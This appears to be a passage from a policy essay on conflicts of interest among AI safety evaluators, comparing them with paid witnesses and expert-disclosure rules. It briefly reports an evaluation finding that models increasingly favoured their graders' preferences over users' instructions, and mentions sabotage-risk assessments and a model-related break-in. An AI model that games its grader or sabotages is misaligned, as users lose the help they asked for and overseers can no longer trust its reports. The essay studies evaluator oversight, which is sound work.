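METR, by contrast, takes no money from AI companies. Its head, Elizabeth Barnes, explained that this is because part of METR's role is to assess the developers' safety arguments independently. She said the work is expensive because METR has to compete with the developers for staff who can follow those arguments, and it pays those staff largely with donors' money.

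This competition for staff may also tie METR to the companies it assesses. If its researchers could get jobs there, they may have some reason to stay on good terms with those companies, even if nobody has made an offer. A list of payments and contracts would not show this incentive. The same incentive applies to almost anyone qualified to do the work, so it is a poor reason to single out METR.

METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it access and free tokens, but it doesn't say how much the tokens are worth. A reader therefore knows who provides the benefit but can't judge whether METR could easily replace it.

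METR also publishes the names of many of its donors, who include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The list is useful but omits what the donors own. As worded, METR's ban on donations from frontier developers' employees does not cover outside investors in those developers or former employees who kept shares.

Epoch's disclosure about its early funding has the same limit. Epoch named Nat Friedman, a technology investor, as the funder of a pilot version of FrontierMath, but readers can't tell from his name alone whether he had a stake in any company that Epoch might test. Neither organisation's disclosures show that it shares an investor with a developer it has assessed. Such a tie would usually be weaker than a fee, because it would influence a report only if the donor wanted a lenient one and the evaluator knew this and cared.

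Not every evaluator thinks refusing payment is the right policy. Apollo Research, in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), argued that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work and that the field should model itself on larger, better-established industries. This position has some merit, because an evaluator that relies on donations can do only as much work as its donors will fund, and those donors may have views of their own that influence the work.

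Some public criticism of evaluators has been about opinions of this kind rather than money from developers. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. If these sympathies affect evaluations, they would more plausibly lead an evaluator to overstate a danger than to hide one for a developer's benefit.

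### What developers could keep out of METR's reports

METR's publication terms have varied a good deal between projects. For its pilot assessment of four developers in early 2026, it wrote a private report for each company and one public report. According to METR's summary in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which non-public evidence went into the public report but had no editorial control over the report.

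The public report also avoided attributing evidence to particular companies. Buck, who works at Redwood Research and posts on LessWrong under that name, wrote that it deliberately made the companies very hard to compare, because comparisons give developers more to lose by sharing information. This is probably true, and METR might not have persuaded four competitors to take part on other terms. But it means a reader can learn about risks across the industry without learning which company to worry about.

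The first embedded assessment, by one METR employee at Anthropic, gave outsiders less information. METR (2026) disclosed that the assessment produced a 26-page report, which Anthropic received, and that some METR staff received a redacted version. The public received a short account. Even METR staff who relied on the redacted version therefore could not fully check their colleague's findings.

Caution was reasonable because Anthropic had by then fixed only some of the weaknesses, and publishing the rest could have helped an attacker. METR added that it was looking for ways to include more detail in future reports. But readers had no way to test METR's judgement that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model.

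Buck calls this approach "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult. An assessor looks at private facts and publishes a conclusion that depends on them, but not the facts themselves. The more a report relies on such evidence, the more its readers need to know about the assessor's ties, because they have to trust the assessor instead of the evidence.

An evaluator can at least tell readers how much they are not seeing, which takes very little effort and reveals no secrets. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, lists the non-public material METR used from Anthropic: a version of the report with five passages missing from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tried to mark where this material had informed its conclusions.

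The second embedded assessment was METR and Redwood's investigation, at OpenAI, of the Hugging Face break-in. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. Charnock and colleagues add that the team had so much material that it delegated a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI, the subject of the investigation, also controlled much of the evidence. This limited what the investigators could conclude, though it doesn't mean OpenAI hid anything.

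Buck publicly addressed Redwood's dependence on developers after a commenter compared AI evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that, in the commenter's telling, kept quiet about fraud at the energy company Enron because Enron was too valuable a client to lose. Buck agreed that the tension was concerning but replied that Redwood was mostly not in that position, because it did not depend much on official relationships with developers. Losing them, Buck said, would be "a bummer" but would not threaten Redwood's existence.

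Redwood's description of its own independence is weak evidence because it comes from Redwood, though it is more specific than most such descriptions. It would be stronger if Redwood also published how much of its work relies on access or computing credits from developers. METR would find it harder to say the same about itself because it depends on developers for access.

### Accenture as evaluator and business partner

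Anthropic and Accenture already had a commercial relationship when they announced the paid evaluation work. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on Claude. Accenture would also treat Anthropic as one of its select strategic partners and set up a Claude consulting practice.

Anthropic added that Accenture would make its programming tool, Claude Code, available to tens of thousands of developers, and that the companies would launch a joint product for corporate technology chiefs. Accenture therefore stands to make money when its clients adopt Claude, and many of its own programmers may come to rely on it. A seriously damaging evaluation would make Claude harder for Accenture's consultants to sell, even if the evaluators' fee were guaranteed and paid in advance.

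Accenture is large enough that it may well not depend on Anthropic financially, but Anthropic has written that evaluators should also not depend operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture's operational independence is more doubtful because it is training tens of thousands of people to use Anthropic's product, although it could presumably switch to another if it had to.

Constellation Research reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) that Accenture had also announced a partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, a few days before announcing a similar one with Anthropic. Having both partnerships makes Accenture less dependent on either company, but it also gives Accenture a commercial interest in a rival of the developer it is testing, which a reader would want to know if the evaluation were harsh.

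Anthropic presents Accenture's commercial experience as an advantage because the firm understands how businesses use AI in practice. This is fair, since much of that knowledge comes from the consulting work that also creates the conflict. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the evaluations, which may keep some distance between the people who test Claude and the people who sell it. The distance will depend on details such as whether the two groups share managers and sales targets.

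Anthropic also acknowledged that many details of embedded evaluation were undecided, and that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

Kalkar and colleagues are more critical. They argue that if evaluation on the developers' terms becomes normal, it will serve the developers more than the public. They too have a professional interest in the question, because they work for organisations in the field, including the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation. The paper lists their affiliations under their names, so readers can take this interest into account.

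Anthropic itself announced both of its ties to Accenture, but a reader has to put the two announcements together to see why the fee may be the less important tie. When Anthropic announced the evaluation work, there were no results yet for either tie to influence.

### The dispute over who controls publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed a few days later that they should have "editorial independence". On October 13, the Reuters article *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. It cited two people familiar with the discussions, who declined to be named because the matter was private.

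The companies worried, according to these people, that findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators who worked inside one developer might carry its secrets to another. The fear is reasonable, given how much embedded evaluators can see. One of the sources said the ideas under discussion included having the developer's employees watch the evaluators as they worked, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

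Both measures could reduce leaks, but they would also make the evaluators less independent. Staff may speak less freely to an outsider while a colleague is listening. An evaluator who can work with only one developer at a time also has more to lose by damaging that relationship. An exclusivity clause would therefore be a side arrangement worth disclosing, even though it is meant to protect secrets and involves no payment.

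Reuters also spoke to an unnamed person who knew about past dealings with the developers. This person said that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which can lead to arguments and redactions. This is the closest the story comes to evidence that a developer's rights have affected what the public reads. But the claim comes from a single source and is about evidence being left out. It doesn't show that a developer has ever made an evaluator change a conclusion.

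The companies' replies suggest that the Reuters story was broadly right. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which summarised the story, said that the negotiations had involved editorial restrictions until October. It also said that Anthropic acknowledged that it approved reports from new evaluators, and that OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information. In this second-hand account, both companies justified their control over publication and did not deny that they had wanted it.

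Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that METR had begun its new work inside the company and would publish the results of its risk assessments. The story may not have influenced the announcement, because the talks had already been changing quickly. Anthropic also named SecureBio as an evaluator and said it was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

METR has a right to publish, but EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic said it doesn't make everything public because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details about computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. It sees deep access for evaluators as the solution, because they can examine what the public can't and share their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

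It is easy to accept that a report should leave out dangerous information, but commercial sensitivity is a weaker reason for removing something, because how a company trained a model may be important evidence about whether the model is safe. A passage could be both a trade secret and embarrassing to the developer, and a reader who sees only the gap can't tell which led to its removal. If METR and Anthropic disagree about such a passage, Anthropic appears to make the final decision.

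## How is a commercial evaluator like a cooperating witness, and how is it different?

A developer acts much as a prosecutor does with a witness when it chooses its evaluator, negotiates the terms, can cut passages from the report and then cites the result as evidence of safety. Yet nobody appears to have published an argument that applies *Giglio* to AI evaluators. Writers on AI oversight usually borrow from business regulation instead. For example, *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) draws on financial auditing to argue for government-mandated AI audits. But financial auditors check accounts against fixed criteria. AI evaluators are closer to witnesses in that they often ask readers to accept judgements that no outsider can check.

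### Who stands where

A developer that cites an evaluation in its safety report is the proponent, the party that offers somebody's findings as proof. The Frontier Model Forum writes that outside assessments may help to "build confidence in safety claims", which is roughly what a prosecutor wants from a witness. Like a jury, the reader has to decide whether to believe somebody else's finding. Many readers are in this position. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which links government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, considers third-party evaluators crucial to the trusted adoption of advanced AI.

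A real weakness in the analogy is that AI evaluation has no close counterpart to Giglio, the defendant. The *Giglio* duty exists to protect one identifiable person who can ask for a new trial. An overly generous test report sends no one to prison, and the people it harms are users, patients or the general public, who take no part in the evaluation and mostly never hear of the report. There is also no verdict for a court to overturn.

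The roles reverse when a regulator relies on an evaluator against a developer, with the regulator as the proponent and the developer in the position of the accused.

| | Criminal trial | Developer cites an evaluation | Regulator relies on an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proponent | Prosecutor | Developer | Regulator |
| Who decides what to believe | Jury | Buyers, insurers, regulators, the public | A court or the regulator itself |
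| Who suffers if the finding is wrong | The accused | Users and the public | Developer |
| Which bias to worry about | Towards guilt | Towards safety | Towards danger |
| Who can question the witness | Defence lawyer | Usually nobody | Developer's lawyers and engineers |

Kalkar and colleagues describe how Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require an independent "skilled person" to review a firm it regulates. The firm pays for the review, whether it or the regulator appoints the reviewer. In the United States, Anthropic has floated a draft bill under which, by their account, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. The evaluator would be the government's most important witness under such a law, and the developer would want to know what anyone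 had promised that witness, as Giglio did.

Here the ties to look for are those that may give an evaluator a reason to exaggerate a danger, such as the hope of more appointments from the regulator or an investor among the developer's competitors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of four outside assessors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over it. OpenAI chose Goodfire voluntarily, so there is little reason for suspicion. But if a regulator were using Goodfire's findings to restrict OpenAI, the investment would probably be the first thing OpenAI's lawyers raised.

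*Giglio* fits this mirror case best, since a public authority is using a witness against someone. But the party at risk also needs the least help checking the finding here, because the developer has the model and its engineers can repeat the test. An ordinary reader of a safety report can't repeat the test or see the evaluator's contract. Disclosure would still help the developer, because its engineers can't learn from testing whether the regulator made the evaluator a promise.

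### What the witness stands to gain

Taliento's reward was his freedom, and Hamer hoped to shorten a 199-year sentence. An evaluator's fee is a much weaker inducement, and it goes to an organisation. The researcher who runs the test usually earns the same salary whatever the report concludes. If only the size of the benefit mattered, the case for disclosure would be weaker for evaluators than for cooperating witnesses.

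The difference is smaller for small evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many of these organisations are vulnerable to direct financial dependence on the companies they assess. If a fifteen-person firm earns half its income from one developer, everyone working on the report will know that losing that client would mean layoffs.

Individuals can also have more at stake than their employers. Bak-Coleman gives the example of an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic during a METR assessment of the company. The assessment's checklist accurately recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, because the question covered only current jobs. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the job talks, so METR seems to have volunteered a fact that the checklist didn't require. A job at a leading developer could easily be worth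 more to a researcher than any bonus from an evaluator, which makes this case about as close as commercial evaluation comes to a personal deal with a witness.

Most cooperating witnesses testify in one case under one deal, and a lawyer who finds the deal can read its terms to the jury. But an evaluator's incentive to be lenient may not come from any single document. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues trace this incentive to the need for continuing demand from AI companies.

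Suppose an evaluator charges a developer a flat fee of $500,000 a year. It expects the developer to renew the contract with a probability of 90% after a favourable report and 60% after a critical one. Its expected fees for next year are then:

- after a favourable report, 0.9 × $500,000 = $450,000
- after a critical report, 0.6 × $500,000 = $300,000

The favourable report is worth an extra $150,000, although no payment depends on the result. The evaluator could truthfully tell readers that it would have earned the same fee whatever it found.

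The incentive may be larger when counted over more than one year. Suppose also that a lost client never returns, and that after this year the chance of renewal stays at 90%. A client who renews now will then stay for ten more years on average and pay $5 million in total, ignoring interest. A favourable report this year raises the chance of keeping that client by 30 percentage points, so it is worth 0.3 × $5 million, or $1.5 million.

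These numbers are invented, and real incentives could be much smaller. If the work costs $400,000, the evaluator loses only $100,000 in profit when a client leaves, and the one-year incentive falls to $30,000. An evaluator with other clients waiting loses even less. Developers may also value criticism. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, following several joint projects. OpenAI invited Apollo back even though one of those projects had found that, as training progressed, models could increasingly favour the preferences of whoever graded them over users' instructions.

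The example does show that a reader would need to know the terms of renewal as well as the fee, because the $500,000 fee reveals almost nothing about the $150,000 incentive. A contract that committed the developer to several years in advance would remove the incentive without changing the fee. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for funding mechanisms that give evaluators confidence they will stay funded after unflattering findings. In the example, this means raising the chance of renewal after such findings from 60% to 90%.

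Repeat business therefore strengthens the case for disclosure, but it also makes disclosure harder. The witnesses in Bagley had a signed form that made their pay depend on an official's satisfaction. Renewal of an evaluator's contract also depends on somebody's satisfaction, but nobody has to write that down. A developer can't disclose the evaluator's private expectations, but it can disclose facts from which a reader might estimate them, such as earlier contracts and any option to renew.

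### Can the finding stand without the witness?

Giglio's jurors had only Taliento's word that Giglio was involved. An evaluator can publish its test questions, code and raw results, so a competent reader can judge the evidence directly. Someone who has checked a mathematical proof doesn't need to ask who paid the mathematician. Being able to check an evaluator's work in the same way weakens the case for disclosing its ties.

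Few evaluations of frontier models are that open, and much of the work depends on judgement. Kalkar and colleagues cite forensic research showing that bias can influence what experts notice, which evidence they pursue and how they present it, even without conscious intent. An evaluator looking for a dangerous capability might try fifty ways of prompting the model or five hundred before concluding that the capability isn't there, and the headline finding would be the same. Unlike an eyewitness who lies about a deal, an evaluator who stopped too early may sincerely believe that the search was thorough, so questions about honesty wouldn't reveal the problem.

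Because bias doesn't always take the form of lying, ties are more important to know about, but disclosing them helps only so much. A reader who learns of a tie still can't tell whether fifty attempts were enough. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from forensic laboratories, which can test their staff by mixing simulated cases into routine work. If an evaluator had found 18 of 20 planted flaws, that result would give readers a better reason to trust it than any declaration of interests.

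Other people can also, in principle, repeat an evaluation, whereas nobody can rerun a conversation between two men about forged money orders. Repeating an evaluation properly requires the same model version and depth of access, and the developer usually controls both. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, welcomed draft European Union rules that would give the European Commission access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to everything a provider's own employees can reach. A regulator with such powers could check an evaluator's work itself, but an insurer reading the same report could not, so the evaluator's ties matter more to the insurer.

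Going to court may not give outsiders quick access either. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes *Cahoo*, a lawsuit over the automated system Michigan used to handle unemployment claims. The plaintiffs asked for documents explaining the system's decision logic and every change to it. State bodies objected that complying could cost more than $1 million and that checking contractors' emails for privileged material would cost another $1.5 million. The court rejected these arguments, but negotiations over file formats stalled for months.

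Trial witnesses also testify under oath, and the other side can cross-examine them. Evaluators don't swear to their reports, and most readers have no chance to question them. This could make disclosure less useful for evaluations, since a defence lawyer has every reason to exploit a witness's deal, while an ordinary reader may skim past a declaration of interests. But without these safeguards, the declaration may also be the only warning the reader gets.

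The second consideration seems stronger. Giglio's lawyer asked Taliento directly about promises of leniency and still did not uncover the one DiPaola had made. If cross-examination couldn't replace disclosure there, the lack of it elsewhere doesn't justify omitting disclosure. Readers have no lawyer to question an evaluator for them, which is a good reason to state the evaluator's ties plainly beside the finding, where they will see them. Evaluators can provide some of the answers that cross-examination would seek, if their contracts allow it. OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research could publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, which Apollo calls an essential part of the pilot.

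### Reputation and the credit-rating agencies

Taliento had confessed to passing forged money orders, so he had little reputation left to protect when he testified, whereas evaluators depend on theirs. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that well-known experts are harder to capture quietly because they have spent decades building a public reputation. Forum AI is describing its own service, but the reasoning is sound within limits. If exposure as a lenient evaluator would cost the firm in the earlier example $1 million of other business, the one-year gain of $150,000 is not worth the risk when the chance of exposure is above 15%.

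That chance may be small. A model that an evaluator wrongly called low-risk may not cause visible harm for years, if ever. Developers may also prefer evaluators known for being easy to work with. Kalkar and colleagues cite a description of "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of the companies they assess, who often belong to the same professional circles.

Credit-rating agencies, which grade bonds and other debts by how likely the borrower is to repay, faced the same pressures despite their famous names and strong commercial interest in being believed. Bush, in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*, explains that Moody's, S&P and Fitch began charging issuers, the borrowers whose debt they rated, in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Before then investors had mostly paid, but others could use the ratings without paying, which hurt profits.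 Charging issuers solved this problem and helped the agencies assess non-public information. AI evaluators face both pressures, because few readers have a reason to pay for a safety report once it is public, and only the developer can provide inside access.

The "issuer-pays" model came under attack after the 2008 financial crisis. Jerome Fons was managing director of credit policy at Moody's until August 2007. According to WatersTechnology's *'Issuer-Pays' Rating Model Draws Fire*, he testified that much of the blame lay with the model's conflicts of interest and with "rating shopping", in which issuers collected preliminary views from several agencies before hiring one.

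The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends the issuer-pays model. It compared the model with alternatives such as charging investors, and concluded that issuer-pays gave the stronger and less biased signal. Even among mortgage-backed securities in the crisis, it found, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This is good evidence that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order. It doesn't show that the best-rated ones deserved their grade, because ratings can all be too high and still be in the right order. An opinion article in the Financial Times cites research suggesting that privately rated bonds get into trouble twice as often as public bonds with the same grade.

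Researchers can make such comparisons because there are many bonds and each one eventually defaults or doesn't. AI evaluators have no comparable record. A conclusion that one model poses a low risk of catastrophe is very hard to check afterwards, so readers have to rely more on what they know about the evaluator.

GlobalCapital's *Dealers should pay for credit ratings* defends the issuer-pays model more modestly, as at least a "well understood conflict of interest". Everyone knows the issuer wants a high rating, while investors might want a rating pushed up or down. This argument has some force against disclosure. Anthropic has already announced that it pays Accenture, so repeating the fact in every report would add little. Jurors can likewise guess that an accomplice the government never charged was hoping for leniency.

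But a general reason for suspicion was not enough in *Napue*, nor was it enough for investors, who knew that issuers paid for ratings but couldn't see the preliminary ratings an issuer had collected and rejected. A developer could likewise try three evaluators and cite only one. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, published on the day Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture, would rule out evaluators with other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture would struggle to meet that condition, since Stanciuc reported that it was already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool. Even when a tie is too obvious to need much announcement, its terms still need to be disclosed.

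### Is a paid expert a better comparison?

An expert witness in a civil case resembles a commercial evaluator more closely than Taliento did. Experts testify to conclusions they reach using their methods and training, charge openly, and often work for the same clients repeatedly. American law generally forbids parties to pay ordinary witnesses more than expenses and lost time, but lets them pay experts a reasonable fee.

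Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure deals with this fee directly. A party that hires an expert to testify must give the other side a written report without waiting for a request. The report must include the expert's opinions and reasons, the facts or data considered, the expert's publications from the past ten years, the cases in which the expert testified during the past four years, and what the expert is being paid for the study and testimony. The list of cases helps reveal repeat business without proof of a promise, because it can show that an expert always appears for the same side. For AI, the equivalent would be a list of the evaluator's earlier work for the developer.

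The rules also cover some discussions of future work. Most communications between a lawyer and a hired expert are protected, but the other side can ask about those that concern compensation. The committee that drafted this exception in 2010 explained that it includes any discussion of further work if the case succeeds, and payments to an organisation associated with the expert. In the renewal example, the other side could therefore ask about any conversation on next year's contract. If nobody mentioned renewal, there would be no conversation to disclose, even though the $150,000 incentive would be the same.

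A party that fails to make the required disclosure normally can't use the expert's evidence unless the failure was substantially justified or harmless, which in practice that party has to show. Under *Giglio*, a defendant who complains that the prosecution withheld evidence must show that the omission mattered. The expert rule is thus stricter about harm for the party that failed to disclose, but more forgiving if that party has a good excuse.

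Its limits are still in dispute. Mayer Brown (2026) reported on a case about the AI prompts used in an expert's work. The side that hired the expert objected that the judge had applied a broad relevance test instead of the narrower expert disclosure rule. In federal criminal cases, the corresponding rule requires disclosure of an expert's opinions, reasons, publications and past cases, but not the fee. A defendant may have to learn about a government expert's pay through cross-examination or the *Giglio* duty, so the two models partly overlap.

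The rules for expert witnesses and cooperating witnesses differ sharply on contingent payment. In most American jurisdictions, a lawyer may not pay an expert a fee that depends on the outcome of the case, but prosecutors may reward a witness's cooperation afterwards, as in *Bagley*. Courts tolerate this largely because an accomplice is sometimes the only person who knows what happened, and because disclosure makes the practice less dangerous. A developer has no such need, since it can pay an evaluator the same fee whatever the result. For commercial evaluators, it makes more sense to start from the expert's rule, forbid payment by result and disclose the ties that remain. The AI Evaluator Forum would go further and forbid any "other reward" contingent on the findings. This could cover a contract that the developer renews only after favourable reports, though it would be hard to prove why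 a developer did not renew.

Courts also have ways of testing experts that readers of AI evaluations lack. The other side can hire its own expert, and the judge can exclude testimony based on an unreliable method. A federal court can also appoint an expert and, in most civil cases, divide the cost between the parties, which is close to the pooled fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose. Where none of these checks is available, the evaluator's written account needs to include more. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends something close to an expert's report, covering the purpose, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations and any potential conflicts of interest. Its minimum list has no separate item for the size of the fee or for earlier work with the same developer.

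The expert rules work well when one legal team hires the expert and knows all the terms. A large developer is more like the prosecutors' office in *Giglio*. Its safety team might commission an evaluation while its sales team signs a consulting deal with the same firm and a recruiter approaches one of the firm's researchers, none of them aware of the others. If the safety team wrote that the evaluator had no other relationship with the company, it would make the same mistake as Golden. The expert rules have no equivalent of Burger's clear holding that one prosecutor's promise counts as the whole office's.

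## Could the rule bind developers or regulators as the law stands?

The government lost a conviction over Golden's mistake because Golden was speaking for the government. If a developer's safety team wrongly told readers that an evaluator had no other business with the company, the Constitution would not apply. The U.S. Supreme Court based *Giglio* on due process, which limits what federal and state governments may do to people. The Department of Justice, in its manual for prosecutors, treats disclosing impeachment evidence as part of the guarantee of a fair trial. A developer that publishes a safety report is a private company, and the report is not part of a trial.

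Heavy regulation would not change this. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a privately owned, state-licensed electricity company cut off Jackson's power without the notice and hearing that due process would require of a public body. The Supreme Court held that the company's decision was not the state's, even though Pennsylvania regulated the company extensively.

A private body can count as part of the government in a few situations, for example when it exercises a power that has traditionally belonged to the state alone. An IVO designated by a state would probably not meet that test, given *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). New York City had designated a private nonprofit to run Manhattan's public-access television channels, and two producers complained that the nonprofit had suspended them for criticising it. The Court held 5–4 that the First Amendment did not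 bind the nonprofit, because running such channels had never been a job for government alone. Product testing has not been one either, since private laboratories have done it for more than a century.

### What regulators owe a company they accuse

*Giglio* would apply in full to the government if prosecutors charged a developer with a crime and called an evaluator as a witness. But regulators mostly work through civil penalties, orders and licences, where courts have given the accused much weaker rights to disclosure. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Policy Statement on Disclosure of Exculpatory Materials* (2009) cites several decisions that refused to extend the *Brady* rule to agency proceedings. In one, a federal appeals court called *Brady* "inapposite" and upheld a labour judge's refusal to order the disclosure of exculpatory material.

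FERC adopted the rule anyway, to be fair and to end uncertainty about its position. Its staff must hand over favourable material without waiting for a request. Once a case goes to a hearing, they must also give the judge a sworn statement of whether they handed any over. FERC's summary of the criminal cases covers *Giglio* and lists informal assurances to a witness among the things prosecutors must disclose, so a promise to an evaluator ought to qualify.

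The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a binding rule, set out in eCFR's *Enforcement and disciplinary proceedings*, that its enforcement staff may not, contrary to *Brady*, withhold documents containing material exculpatory evidence. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) applies the Brady rule through its own decisions, according to FERC. Separately, CFTC's *Rules of Practice; Final Rules*, adopted in 1998, gives the accused broad access to investigation documents and requires each side to provide relevant information about its expert witnesses. The Department of Transportation adopted the Brady rule most recently, in *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), in force since May 2026. That adoption could matter for AI fairly soon, because the department includes the agency that regulates the safety of self-driving cars.

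| Agency | What its staff must hand over | What happens if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| FERC | Favourable material they received in discovery or while investigating | The judge can order disclosure; the policy sets no other remedy |
| SEC | Documents containing material exculpatory evidence | A new hearing, if the accused shows that the failure was not harmless |
| CFTC | Investigation documents, witness statements and information about experts | A new hearing, if the accused shows prejudice |
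| Department of Transportation | Material favourable evidence known to enforcement staff | The department's general counsel may exclude evidence, replace the enforcement team or restart the case |

Other agencies differ in how far they apply the Brady rule. The Federal Election Commission endorsed the Brady principles in its *Agency procedure for document and information disclosure during enforcement* (2011). An Energy Department rule, *Disclosure of documents* (eCFR), lets a defendant obtain exculpatory information, but only on written request. FERC reported that, as of 2009, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Labor Relations Board had declined to apply the Brady rule at all.

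These versions are weaker than the original in ways that matter for evaluators. The SEC's rule covers documents, so it might miss an informal promise, as DiPaola's to Taliento seems to have been. If an SEC official told an evaluator over lunch that a tough report would lead to more work, there might be no document to disclose. FERC does not make its staff search beyond the material they receive while investigating, and the Department of Transportation's duty extends to what its enforcement staff know. Suppose the purchasing office signed the evaluator's contract, with an option to renew, and the lawyers running the case never saw it. *Kyles* would require a prosecutor to find out about the contract, but under these policies the lawyers might be able to say truthfully that they had disclosed everything they had.

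In another respect, the transportation rule is much stricter than *Giglio*. It bars any employee or contractor from taking part in an enforcement action, in any capacity, if they have a financial interest that the outcome would affect. An evaluator paid a bonus for each successful case would clearly have such an interest. It is harder to say whether the hope of contract renewal counts, and the department doesn't discuss it.

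The department also considered letting companies seek discipline against officials who broke the rules. Some commenters warned that inspectors would start deferring to the companies they inspect, and the department dropped the idea. It decided a complaint should lead only to relief that benefits the company, much as *Giglio* provides relief to a defendant.

An industry association and the New York State Bar Association argued to the CFTC that, when its staff failed to produce documents, the staff should have to show that the failure had done no harm. The CFTC refused, partly because even criminal defendants usually have to show prejudice and partly because proving a negative can be impossible. Its reasoning is less convincing for a hidden tie, because the agency knows what it promised the evaluator and when, while the accused company has to guess how a hearing would have gone if it had known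 about the tie.

A new administration can also remove these protections. In August 2020 Paul Ray, a senior White House budget official, advised all departments to bring their civil cases into line with *Brady*, *Giglio* and *Kyles*. His memo, *Implementation of Section 6 of Executive Order 13924* (Ray, 2020), was written to carry out an order by President Trump. Six months later President Biden revoked that order in *Executive Order 14018* (Biden, 2021), and the Department of Transportation cancelled its own rules that April. Polyweave Packaging, which the department had penalised, sued over the loss of these protections, and a federal court in Kentucky ruled for the department, according to the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Due Process Protections in Agency Enforcement Actions*. The company appealed. Five years later the department brought the rules back and described its new *Brady*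 duty as voluntary.

Some lawyers think agencies should not be free to choose whether to follow the Brady rule. *Hold Fast the Keys to the Kingdom*, a student note in the *Minnesota Law Review*, argues that the rule should govern formal adjudications at every federal agency, because a government lawyer's duty to seek justice rather than victory also applies outside the criminal courts. In Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Fights for Brady Evidence Rule in Civil False Claims Case*, the defence lawyer Patric Hooper asked why the government should have to disclose Brady evidence in criminal and administrative cases but not in civil ones. The usual answer is that civil defendants have less to lose and better ways to get evidence themselves. That is often true, but an order to withdraw a frontier model could cost its developer far more than the $2,300 the bank lost to Giglio's fraud.

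### If a regulator relied on a paid evaluator

If an agency with no such policy paid an evaluator, promised it more work, and then blocked a model based on its report, the developer would still have a reasonable constitutional argument. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), an engineer lost his security clearance, and with it his career, because of statements by people he could not question. The Supreme Court ruled for him on the narrow ground that neither Congress nor the President had authorised such a procedure. But Chief Justice Earl Warren also wrote that when the government seriously injures someone based on disputed facts, it must disclose its evidence so that the person can try to show it is untrue.

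Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much procedure is due by weighing the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the likely value of an extra safeguard against the burden it would place on the government. Disclosing an evaluator's contract would be almost no burden, and it could reveal a promise that rerunning the test would not. The agency could reply that the developer can already challenge the evaluator at a hearing, and a court might accept that. The decisions FERC collected suggest that a court would be reluctant to announce a general Brady duty, even if it thought this developer should see the contract.

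More of these disputes may end up in ordinary courts. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not seek civil penalties for fraud before its own judges, because the defendant had a right to a jury. The Department of Transportation believes that many or all of its penalty statutes fall outside this holding. Where an agency must sue in federal court, the developer can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, like any civil defendant, so it has less need of the Brady rule.

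None of this helps the public when the mistake favours the developer. If a regulator licensed a dangerous model because a paid evaluator had called it safe, the people at risk would probably learn about the evaluator's ties only after someone had been hurt and had sued.

### Evaluations as evidence in a lawsuit

California's IVO law directly addresses lawsuits claiming that an AI system caused harm. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), whether an audit met a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. So a developer can cite an audit as evidence that it took care, and the jury can decide how much weight to give it.

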